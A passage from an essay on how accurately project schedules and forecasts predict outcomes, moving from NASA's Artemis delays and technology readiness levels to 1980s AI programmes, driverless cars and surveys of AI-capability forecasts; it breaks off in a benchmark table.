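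Sceptics have been wrong about SpaceX too. In 2013 an executive of Arianespace, then the leading commercial launch company, called reusable rockets a dream. SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and reused one in March 2017. In 2024 it launched Falcon rockets more than 130 times, about as many launches as the Shuttle made in thirty years. The larger Falcon Heavy, which Musk had announced for 2013, flew in 2018, so anyone who concluded from the missed date that it would never fly was more wrong than Musk.

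Part of the difference from the Shuttle was demand. SpaceX created its own demand by launching thousands of satellites for its internet service, Starlink, which gave it a reason to fly the same boosters dozens of times. SpaceX also attempted less than the Shuttle program did. It dropped an early plan to recover the Falcon 9's upper stage and still throws that stage away.

### Artemis

Artemis is NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon. It uses a new rocket called the Space Launch System (SLS), a capsule called Orion, and a lander that NASA buys from a private company. *NASA Artemis Programs* (Russell, 2024) gives the original dates. Artemis I, an uncrewed test, was due in November 2018 and flew in November 2022. Artemis II, which took astronauts around the Moon, was due in April 2023 and flew in April 2026. The landing was due in September 2024.

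The 2024 date for the Artemis landing had political origins. NASA had been working towards 2028 until the White House brought the date forward in 2019. In February 2026, NASA changed Artemis III from the landing mission to a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. In an October update, NASA (2026) still scheduled these missions for 2027 and 2028 respectively. The landing is therefore back at its pre-2019 date, at least three years later than the 2024 target.

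The new step makes NASA's Artemis programme more like Apollo. *NASA abruptly adds a new step to its path to moon landing* (Wattles, 2026) quotes NASA's head, Jared Isaacman: "We didn’t go right to Apollo 11." Under the old plan, astronauts would have gone from a flight around the Moon straight to a landing, in a lander no crew had ever docked with. In Discover's *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions*, another NASA official says the steps should be big enough to make progress but not so big that they add unnecessary risk. An extra milestone can make a plan more credible, even though it looks like a delay.

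### Technology readiness levels

Schedules are riskier when they depend on undemonstrated technology, as the schedule for NASA's Artemis lunar lander does. SpaceX plans to use a version of Starship that must refuel in orbit from other Starships before leaving for the Moon. In November 2023, *NASA Artemis Programs*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), described limited progress on this technology. As of May 2026, SpaceX had still not demonstrated the transfer.

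Engineers describe such gaps with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 to 9. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) presents the scale as a way to compare the maturity of different technologies. At level 1, someone has an idea for using a scientific result. Around level 4, components work in a laboratory. At level 6, a representative prototype works in conditions like those it will meet in use, and at level 9 the technology operates routinely as part of a finished system. A noise-reducing jet nozzle climbed the scale in about seven years, a pace one NASA manager called "almost meteoric."

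GAO recommends reaching level 6 by the preliminary design review, at about the time NASA commits itself to a cost and a date. GAO's guide to readiness assessments supports this with four development programmes:

| Product | TRLs of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour munition | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
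| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The contrast is striking, but it rests on only four cases. Both late products were army weapons and both on-time ones were commercial, so the customer may explain part of the difference. GAO notes that the army kept changing the Comanche's scope and funding. The cases come from GAO's *Best Practices*, a 1999 study of 23 technologies. It found that before starting product development, successful developers had made sure the technology could do what the product needed.

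The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme had used half its schedule and budget, five years and $12 billion, when the Government Accountability Office found that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The Pentagon cancelled what remained of the programme in 2011.

NASA projects have continued to launch late even as their technology has become more mature by the design review. GAO reported in 2014 that 63% of projects met its standard for technology maturity at that review, up from 29% in 2010. In 2020, it reported that the average launch delay in 2019 was 13 months and that costs had grown by almost 28%.

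Engineers also can't tell from a readiness level how long the next level will take. And the scale works only if they can name the technologies that the finished system needs. The lander's engineers know that fuel transfer is the missing technology. If nobody knows how to build a system, a list of the technologies it needs may leave out the most important one.

### How late NASA's projects are

GAO's *NASA* (2026), the latest annual assessment of the agency's major projects, covers 18 projects in development. Together they were 14 years behind their original schedules and nearly $4.7 billion over their original budgets. Only two slipped over the past year, by a month each.

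That sounds like a well-run portfolio, but most of the 18 projects haven't finished, and a project that is still under way can report no delay simply because nobody has revised its date. GAO counts the lunar lander as on time even though its key demonstrations were already more than a year late, because they had not yet pushed it past its official deadline. Four of the 18 had finished:

| Project | Delay | Cost overrun |
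|---|---|---|
| IMAP, a space probe | 3 months early | 4% under budget |
| NISAR, a radar satellite | 2.8 years | 47% |
| Orion | 3.0 years | 51% |
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, a quiet supersonic aircraft | 3.8 years | 64% |

These four probably did worse than NASA projects usually do. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 projects finished or nearly finished since 2009, 30 of which kept their overruns below 15%. Three Artemis projects accounted for almost half of the total overrun. Because a few projects overrun by far more than most, a planner who budgets for a typical overrun will be badly unprepared for a large one.

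NASA does finish nearly everything it starts to build. Of the 52 major projects in GAO's annual reviews since 2009 whose development has ended, NASA cancelled only three, and two others launched but failed to reach orbit. These projects had all reached development, by which stage NASA has usually settled the design and found the money. The two Mars plans never came close to that stage. Once builders have working prototypes and a budget, their schedule is therefore strong evidence that what they are building will exist, but much weaker evidence of the year. A schedule published before then is poor evidence of either.

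### The planning fallacy and reference classes

In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take despite knowing that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55.

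Kahneman explained this by distinguishing an inside view from an outside view. Someone who takes the inside view imagines the steps of the plan and adds up their durations. This leaves out the many things that could go wrong, each unlikely on its own. Someone who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects took. In the 1970s Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued and took eight years to finish.

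Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, argues that sponsors often deliberately understate costs and times because low estimates win approval. GAO's guide similarly warns that managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance helps them get funding. The forecast of 514 Shuttle flights may have been deliberately optimistic, since the economic case for building the Shuttle needed a high flight rate.

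Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. GAO did a simple version for the lunar lander in 2023, when NASA was planning to land in December 2025:

- NASA allowed 79 months from the start of the project to launch, which puts the start in May 2019.
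- NASA's major projects launched since 2010 had taken 92 months on average.
- The lander would need 13 months more than planned if it took the average time, which moves the landing from December 2025 to January 2027.

This forecast was more accurate than both NASA's date and the September 2026 date that NASA adopted two months later. It will still be at least a year too early if the landing happens in 2028. The likely reason, which GAO had pointed out, is that most projects in the class did not carry people. The class also included only projects that had launched, which left out any that were still struggling.

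A narrower reference class is new American systems for human spaceflight. Apollo met its public deadline. The Shuttle, Orion and SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule each carried their first crews about three years late, and Boeing's Starliner capsule about seven years late. The SLS first flew four years late, as GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) confirms. The median delay is three years. Because these delays are measured from the original dates, the forecaster should add the median to the original landing date of September 2024, which gives September 2027.

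NASA has already ruled out that date in its own plan. Since the landing won't happen before 2028, a forecaster should drop the four cases with shorter delays. The remaining two, the SLS and Starliner, imply landings in September 2028 and September 2031. Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, and the SLS is part of Artemis itself, but they suggest that NASA will meet a 2028 date only if little else goes wrong.

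The choice of reference class thus changed the forecast by years, and the method does not specify which class to use. It can also make forecasts too pessimistic. In 1961, a forecaster who judged Apollo by the usual record of new rockets and aircraft would probably have expected it to miss its deadline, even though few of those projects had a comparable budget or political urgency.

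## AI programmes planned in stages, from the Fifth Generation to driverless cars

Since the early 1980s, governments and companies have tried to plan AI much as NASA planned its lunar lander, with budgets, stages and dated milestones. NASA's engineers knew that refuelling in orbit was the step their lander still lacked, but people planning AI have seldom known so exactly what was missing.

The plans of the 1980s built on the commercial success of expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, worked out the parts needed for each customer's computer order, and by 1986 it was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser thinks the decade's optimism was mostly about useful programs like these, and less about human-level AI. But some planners expected that enough rules, and machines fast enough to apply them,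 would produce much more capable AI.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

The most famous of these plans came from JIPDEC, a government-backed Japanese computing centre. Its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) lists 26 research themes and sets 1990 as the target year for a prototype. JIPDEC expected the new machines to have intelligence approaching that of a human being.

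The central hardware target was the speed of logical inference. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding that a robin has wings because robins are birds and birds have wings. Computers of the time could do 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. The planners also set targets for what the machines would do, some specific enough to check.

| Target for the end of the project | When and how someone reached it |
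|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | 1992, at the low end, on the project's own machines |
| Typing out speech, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words | 1997 for English, with statistical models of speech |
| Playing Go at amateur grade 1, like a good club player | About 2009, with programs that played out thousands of random games from each position |
| Translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy | Probably the late 2010s, with neural networks trained on existing translations |

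The last date is uncertain because the planners never defined 90% accuracy. They said only that human translators would handle the other 10%.

The Fifth Generation project began in 1982. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, an outside assessment from 1992, Tärnlund wrote that its parallel machines performed about 100 million inferences a second and judged that this more than met the speed target. He added that these inferences might not be quite the same unit as in the original target. The project had started with the logic language Prolog, but the machines ran a new language, KL1, which lacked Prolog's built-in search. An inference in KL1 may therefore have involved less computation than one in Prolog.

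Assessments of the Fifth Generation project as a whole differ because people evaluated different things. Tärnlund evaluated the research plan for parallel computing, not the wider vision. The *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, lists a parallel operating system, database software and a theorem prover among the achievements, but no translator or Go player. An official whose account appears in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) thought the project had met its objectives "to a certain extent". A 1992 New York Times article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals.

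Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, had been more cautious than its foreign admirers. Creative Computing (1984) reported that he thought it unrealistic to expect applications such as better catches for fishing fleets from the first ten years.

A lack of money may explain part of the shortfall. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, wrote that the government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies at least to match it. The government spent 54 billion yen, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to $417 million. The dollar figures are close only because the yen had risen. At the 1981 rate of about 220 to the dollar, $450 million would have been nearly 100 billion yen. But the part of the project that worked was the hardware, which was expensive, so a lack of money may not explain why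 the rest fell short.

The special hardware also isolated the project. According to *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, most of the software ran only on the project's own machines, so other researchers could not try it and report problems. Meanwhile, ordinary processors were getting faster every year. The ministry eventually gave the software away and paid for two more years of work to make it run on standard computers.

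But cheaper and more open machines would still have lacked intelligence. Inferences per second measure how fast a computer applies its rules. The measure doesn't cover how the computer gets those rules or whether any of them fit the case at hand. The planners had research themes on learning and knowledge, but they only knew how to reach the speed target.

### DARPA's autonomous vehicle

Partly in response to Japan, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. It cost about a billion dollars over ten years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. DARPA wanted to combine better chips and AI software in three military applications: an electronic assistant for pilots, a battle management system for the navy, and a self-driving vehicle.

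The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists the vehicle's target speeds. The vehicle was meant to reach 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and 5 km/h off-road in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989. In its first public run, in 1985, it covered about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 km/h. Accounts of its highest road speed range from about 20 to 30 km/h. In 1987 it crossed about 600 metres of rough ground, again at about 3 km/h, and DARPA wound down the tests soon afterwards.

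Other vehicles did reach 80 km/h. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove a van at 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway. In the early 1990s researchers at Carnegie Mellon University passed 80 km/h using a small neural network trained to steer on examples of a person driving. But these vehicles mostly kept to their lane. Driving fast on a clear road was one of the easier parts of driving, so anyone who used the 1990 speed milestone to judge how close driverless vehicles were would have been wrong by decades.

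In *Strategic computing*, their history of the programme, Roland and Shiman credit it with significant technical successes but not with achieving machine intelligence. They also argue that a common goal did not solve the problem of coordinating the separate research programmes, and that it is hard to see how it could have. The schedule assumed that chips, computer designs and vision software would all be ready when the vehicle needed them, so a delay in any one of them could hold up the demonstration.

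### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan. He thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that nobody can be in two cities at once. To fix this, he had people write this knowledge down as explicit rules.

Lenat planned Cyc in three stages. Staff would first enter knowledge by hand for about ten years. By the mid-1990s Cyc would then know enough to learn mostly by reading, with people available to answer its questions. Eventually it would run out of things to read and start making discoveries. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

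His team went far past both figures. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of rules and assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work, but it still depended heavily on knowledge that people entered by hand. Companies did pay to use it, but reaching 250,000 rules mainly showed that more were needed. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, says that Cyc mostly highlighted the limitations of symbolic AI, the approach in which people write a machine's knowledge out as rules.

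Cyc is the clearest case of a team meeting its milestones while the date for reaching its goal kept slipping. Lenat could count rules, but he had no way to measure how many a machine would need before it could learn by itself. After each missed deadline, it was therefore still possible that a few million more rules would be enough.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would not require anyone to write down what a mind knows. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, divided the task into scanning a brain, turning the images into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. They didn't know how much detail the model would need, so they estimated the hardware required for several levels of detail.

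If simplified nerve cells were enough, emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which they expected a $1 million computer to manage in 2019 at the earliest. A detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour would take 10²² operations a second and push the date to 2033. If that level of detail was enough, they thought human emulations should be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

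The first hardware date was too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second in the public rankings, did so in 2022 and cost around $600 million. Scanning has gone better. In October 2024 an international team published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. Software traced most of the cells through the microscope images, and people corrected its mistakes. Researchers then used the diagram to build a simplified simulation of the whole brain, and correctly predicted many of the cells that respond when a fly tastes sugar.

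That is progress along the planned route, but a wiring diagram is a long way from an emulation. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete diagram for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, still does not count the worm as fully emulated. The diagram shows which cells connect, but leaves out much of what determines how strongly they affect each other and how chemicals in the brain change the cells' behaviour. Researchers need recordings from living brains to fill those gaps, and the report finds that recording lags behind mapping.

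Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for emulating mammal brains have not yet passed, and few people have been paid to pursue the whole plan, so it remains largely untested. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many nerve cells as a fly's, and work on the worm suggests that size isn't the only obstacle.

### Driverless cars, from desert races to company dates

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. DARPA tried to speed up the research with a race. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best of them travelled a little over seven miles. In a second race in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

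Anyone who extrapolated from the first race would have been far too pessimistic about the second. The second race then encouraged too much optimism, because DARPA had given the teams a detailed list of satellite-navigation points to follow and the desert had no oncoming traffic or pedestrians. DARPA added traffic in 2007, in a mock town, and six vehicles finished, but Congress's 2015 goal was still not met.

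Google hired several of the leading competitors and began its own project in 2009. Google's founders challenged the team to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over, and it did so in 2010. But the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Google's milestone of ten routes, 1,000 miles in total, was far from the goal because it was too short a test to show that the cars were as safe as human drivers. If fatal crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a perfect record over n miles rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a car would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that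 it was at least as safe.

Car companies and their suppliers nevertheless announced dates, mostly between 2017 and 2021.

| Who, and when | Stated date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people using driverless cars within five years | First driverless rides for the general public in 2020, in one area |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A coast-to-coast drive without human control by the end of 2017 | Missed |
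| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Abandoned; its self-driving partner closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco in 2022; abandoned in 2024 |
| Waymo, formerly Google's project, 2018 | Driverless rides for the public that year | 2020 |

Many of these dates were targets, and companies competing for investors and engineers had reasons to set early ones. They still misled people who read them as forecasts. Waymo's date was wrong by only two years, much less than most, but Waymo had already been working for nine years and its plan covered only one easy area.

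### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thought the industry's dates were absurd. On 1 January 2018 he published his own predictions, and he has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also revisits 20 predictions by executives and finds that none of the 18 that had fallen due had come true, even late.

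Brooks predicted the years up to 2021 much more accurately than the executives did. How accurate he was about later years depends on what counts as driverless. In 2018 he wrote that, before 2032, no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area. By January 2025 he had conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he refused to count it as driverless because its cars can request help from remote staff.

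Brooks has a serious point about the remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Remote staff also raise costs, and cheaper rides were much of the reason for removing the driver. But Brooks's 2018 prediction did not mention remote help. His complaint that Waymo often chooses where to pick him up is a better defence under the original wording. Even so, most passengers would probably say that the service he predicted for 2032 or later arrived eight years early.

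Brooks's predictions are safer than they look, because in most of them he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it stays correct if the event happens fifty years later or never. Brooks judges himself more strictly than this. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and he calls that far too optimistic because their share in 2025 was still under 10%.

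Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In January 2026 Waymo was in five cities and had promised five more that year, and Brooks pointed out that it would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Brooks will probably still be right, but the margin depends on how one counts, because a single metropolitan area can include several of the 100 biggest cities, as Phoenix and its suburbs do.

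### Driverless taxis in late 2026

AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars make about half a million trips a week. That is about the same as in May, when the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) gave the company's target for the year as a million. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But driverless taxis are nowhere near replacing the private car, which many of the early predictions were about.

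Motorways have caused the most trouble recently, although research cars could follow motorway lanes in the 1990s and it seemed natural to expect driverless cars there first. Waymo had been aiming at motorways since 2009 but did not offer passengers motorway rides until November 2025, five years after it started on suburban streets. Its co-head Dmitri Dolgov called motorway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A car that can't handle a situation on a side street can usually stop, but stopping in fast traffic is dangerous.

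Waymo then had to withdraw its driverless freeway service twice. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere it operates. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). A forecaster who had marked driverless freeway service as achieved in 2025 would have had to reverse that judgment a year later.

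### The route nobody planned

The planners of the 1980s identified many of the right abilities. JIPDEC wanted computers that could converse in everyday language, answer questions from stored knowledge, translate documents, and write programs from descriptions in ordinary words. Language models now do all of this. They are neural networks that learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and most use a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Neither the Fifth Generation plan nor Lenat's had a milestone for anything like this training method.

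Language models are in some ways the reverse of what JIPDEC and Lenat planned. JIPDEC complained that existing computers were designed mainly for numerical calculation and wanted machines built for logic instead, but a language model consists almost entirely of numerical calculation. Lenat thought a machine would need a huge stock of handwritten rules before it could learn much by reading. Language models learned from reading without those rules, so in effect they skipped his first stage and reached his second.

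The older programmes got some things right. The Fifth Generation's researchers bet on large numbers of processors working in parallel, and companies now train language models on many thousands of chips at once. Carnegie Mellon's steering network learned from examples, as most of today's AI does. But nobody could have predicted when ChatGPT would arrive by checking progress against the original plans, because the parallel machines ran a different kind of program from today's language models and the steering network was tiny.

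Brooks came closer than most. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, since the key paper appeared in 2017, but admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic rules. A strict grader could mark the prediction wrong, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

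Roadmaps can make a goal seem nearer or further away than it is, because progress can come by routes nobody planned. In 2016 car makers had prototypes of driverless cars on the road and a list of remaining steps, while nobody had a credible schedule for a machine that could discuss almost any subject. Such a machine reached the general public in 2022, when driverless taxis served only parts of a few cities. A forecaster who had judged each goal by how much of its published plan was complete would have wrongly expected driverless cars to arrive first.

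## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2016

Brooks is unusual in grading his own predictions every year. Since 2016, surveys and contests have made it possible to grade hundreds of forecasters at a time. Participants give probabilities or predict scores on named benchmarks, and many of the dates they made forecasts for have passed. The founders of AI mostly expected too much too soon, but recent forecasters have more often expected too little, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer.

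### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. She repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2024 survey, her team emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

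The main question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Analysts fit a curve to each person's points, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. A separate question asks when machines could take over every occupation.

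The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches a 50% probability. Respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last two columns should be close together, because a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. But they were 56 years apart in 2024, and they moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot, so the wording had a large effect. Forecasts that depend this much on wording are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

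Between surveys, the forecast date for "every task" moved earlier three times in a row, by 19 years in total. Forecasters who use all the evidence can't predict which way their next revision will go, because if they expect to move a date earlier, they should move it now. Three revisions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that researchers were slow to respond to progress.

### Thirty-two milestones

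Nobody can yet judge the forecast dates for human-level AI, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In 2023, *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Alexander, checked these forecasts against events. By his count, the 2016 respondents had put six milestones too early and six too late, and had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range, because AI had still not done it.

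The 2022 respondents answered the same questions far less accurately. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected, and none arrived on time or late. They expected that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but a program had reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

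Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, but it is unlikely that the field had become so much worse at forecasting in six years. Alexander suggests that people choose a lead time that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, whatever the year. A guess of "six or seven years" for a moderately hard task was about right in 2016 but much too long in 2022. The median milestone date was three years later in the second survey than in the first. It would have been six years later if respondents had repeated the same lead times, and unchanged if they had given the same dates.

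The good result of the 2016 survey was partly luck. Respondents in 2022 predicted the order of milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. The 2016 forecasts also look less accurate now than they did in 2023, because some of their most distant dates were decades too late. For example, respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066.

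Contest forecasters have had trouble with distant dates too. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, the crowd's date for a fairly modest version of general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The date then drifted later until April 2022, when it dropped sharply, probably because of a Google paper on a larger language model, although the paper mostly confirmed a trend forecasters already knew about.

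### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors have been about mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system then scored about 7% on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. At the end of June 2022 Google announced a system that scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had predicted for 2025.

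The same forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They expected a top score of 57%, but the best system reached 67.5%. Their errors were smaller on the two vision benchmarks than on the language model benchmarks. They came within about two points on recognising actions in videos, and were about four points too high on recognising images altered to fool the system.

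The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were either experts or superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
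| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count them as one large error than four separate ones.

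The researcher surveys were further off on a harder question: when AI would solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. The median answer in the 2023 survey was 27 years (VentureBeat, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*), which implies 2050. A year later the median was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the fluid-flow result holds up, the 2054 forecast was about 28 years too late.

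In the same survey, respondents estimated that machines would probably do every task better than people by 2042, but they gave a date twelve years later for solving a Millennium problem. These answers are inconsistent if proving a famous conjecture counts as a task. Respondents may have imagined an average worker when they answered the first question and a great mathematician when they answered the second.

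Other forecasters were less wrong, but few expected the result so soon. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly polls a panel of experts. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict the result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

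Todd says he erred because he expected a larger gap between answering hard problems with known solutions and having new ideas. His expectation was reasonable, and Armstrong and Sotala had likewise treated work that needs a new insight as much harder to schedule than work that needs only effort. But in mathematics a computer can often check whether an attempt has succeeded, which lets developers train a system on enormous numbers of attempts. Todd's error is therefore weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

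### Judgement against simple extrapolation

In the 2022 tournament, neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. These results cover the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute graded them. The 38 questions were about AI, energy, weapons and other subjects.

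The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored rules that predict no surprises. Their success therefore doesn't show that extrapolation is the best way to forecast AI.

The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to their views of long-term risk, so a reader can't use these scores to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

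Forecasters in a later survey did much better on AI. In *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter about AI progress or its posts on social media, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results for five benchmarks.

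| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
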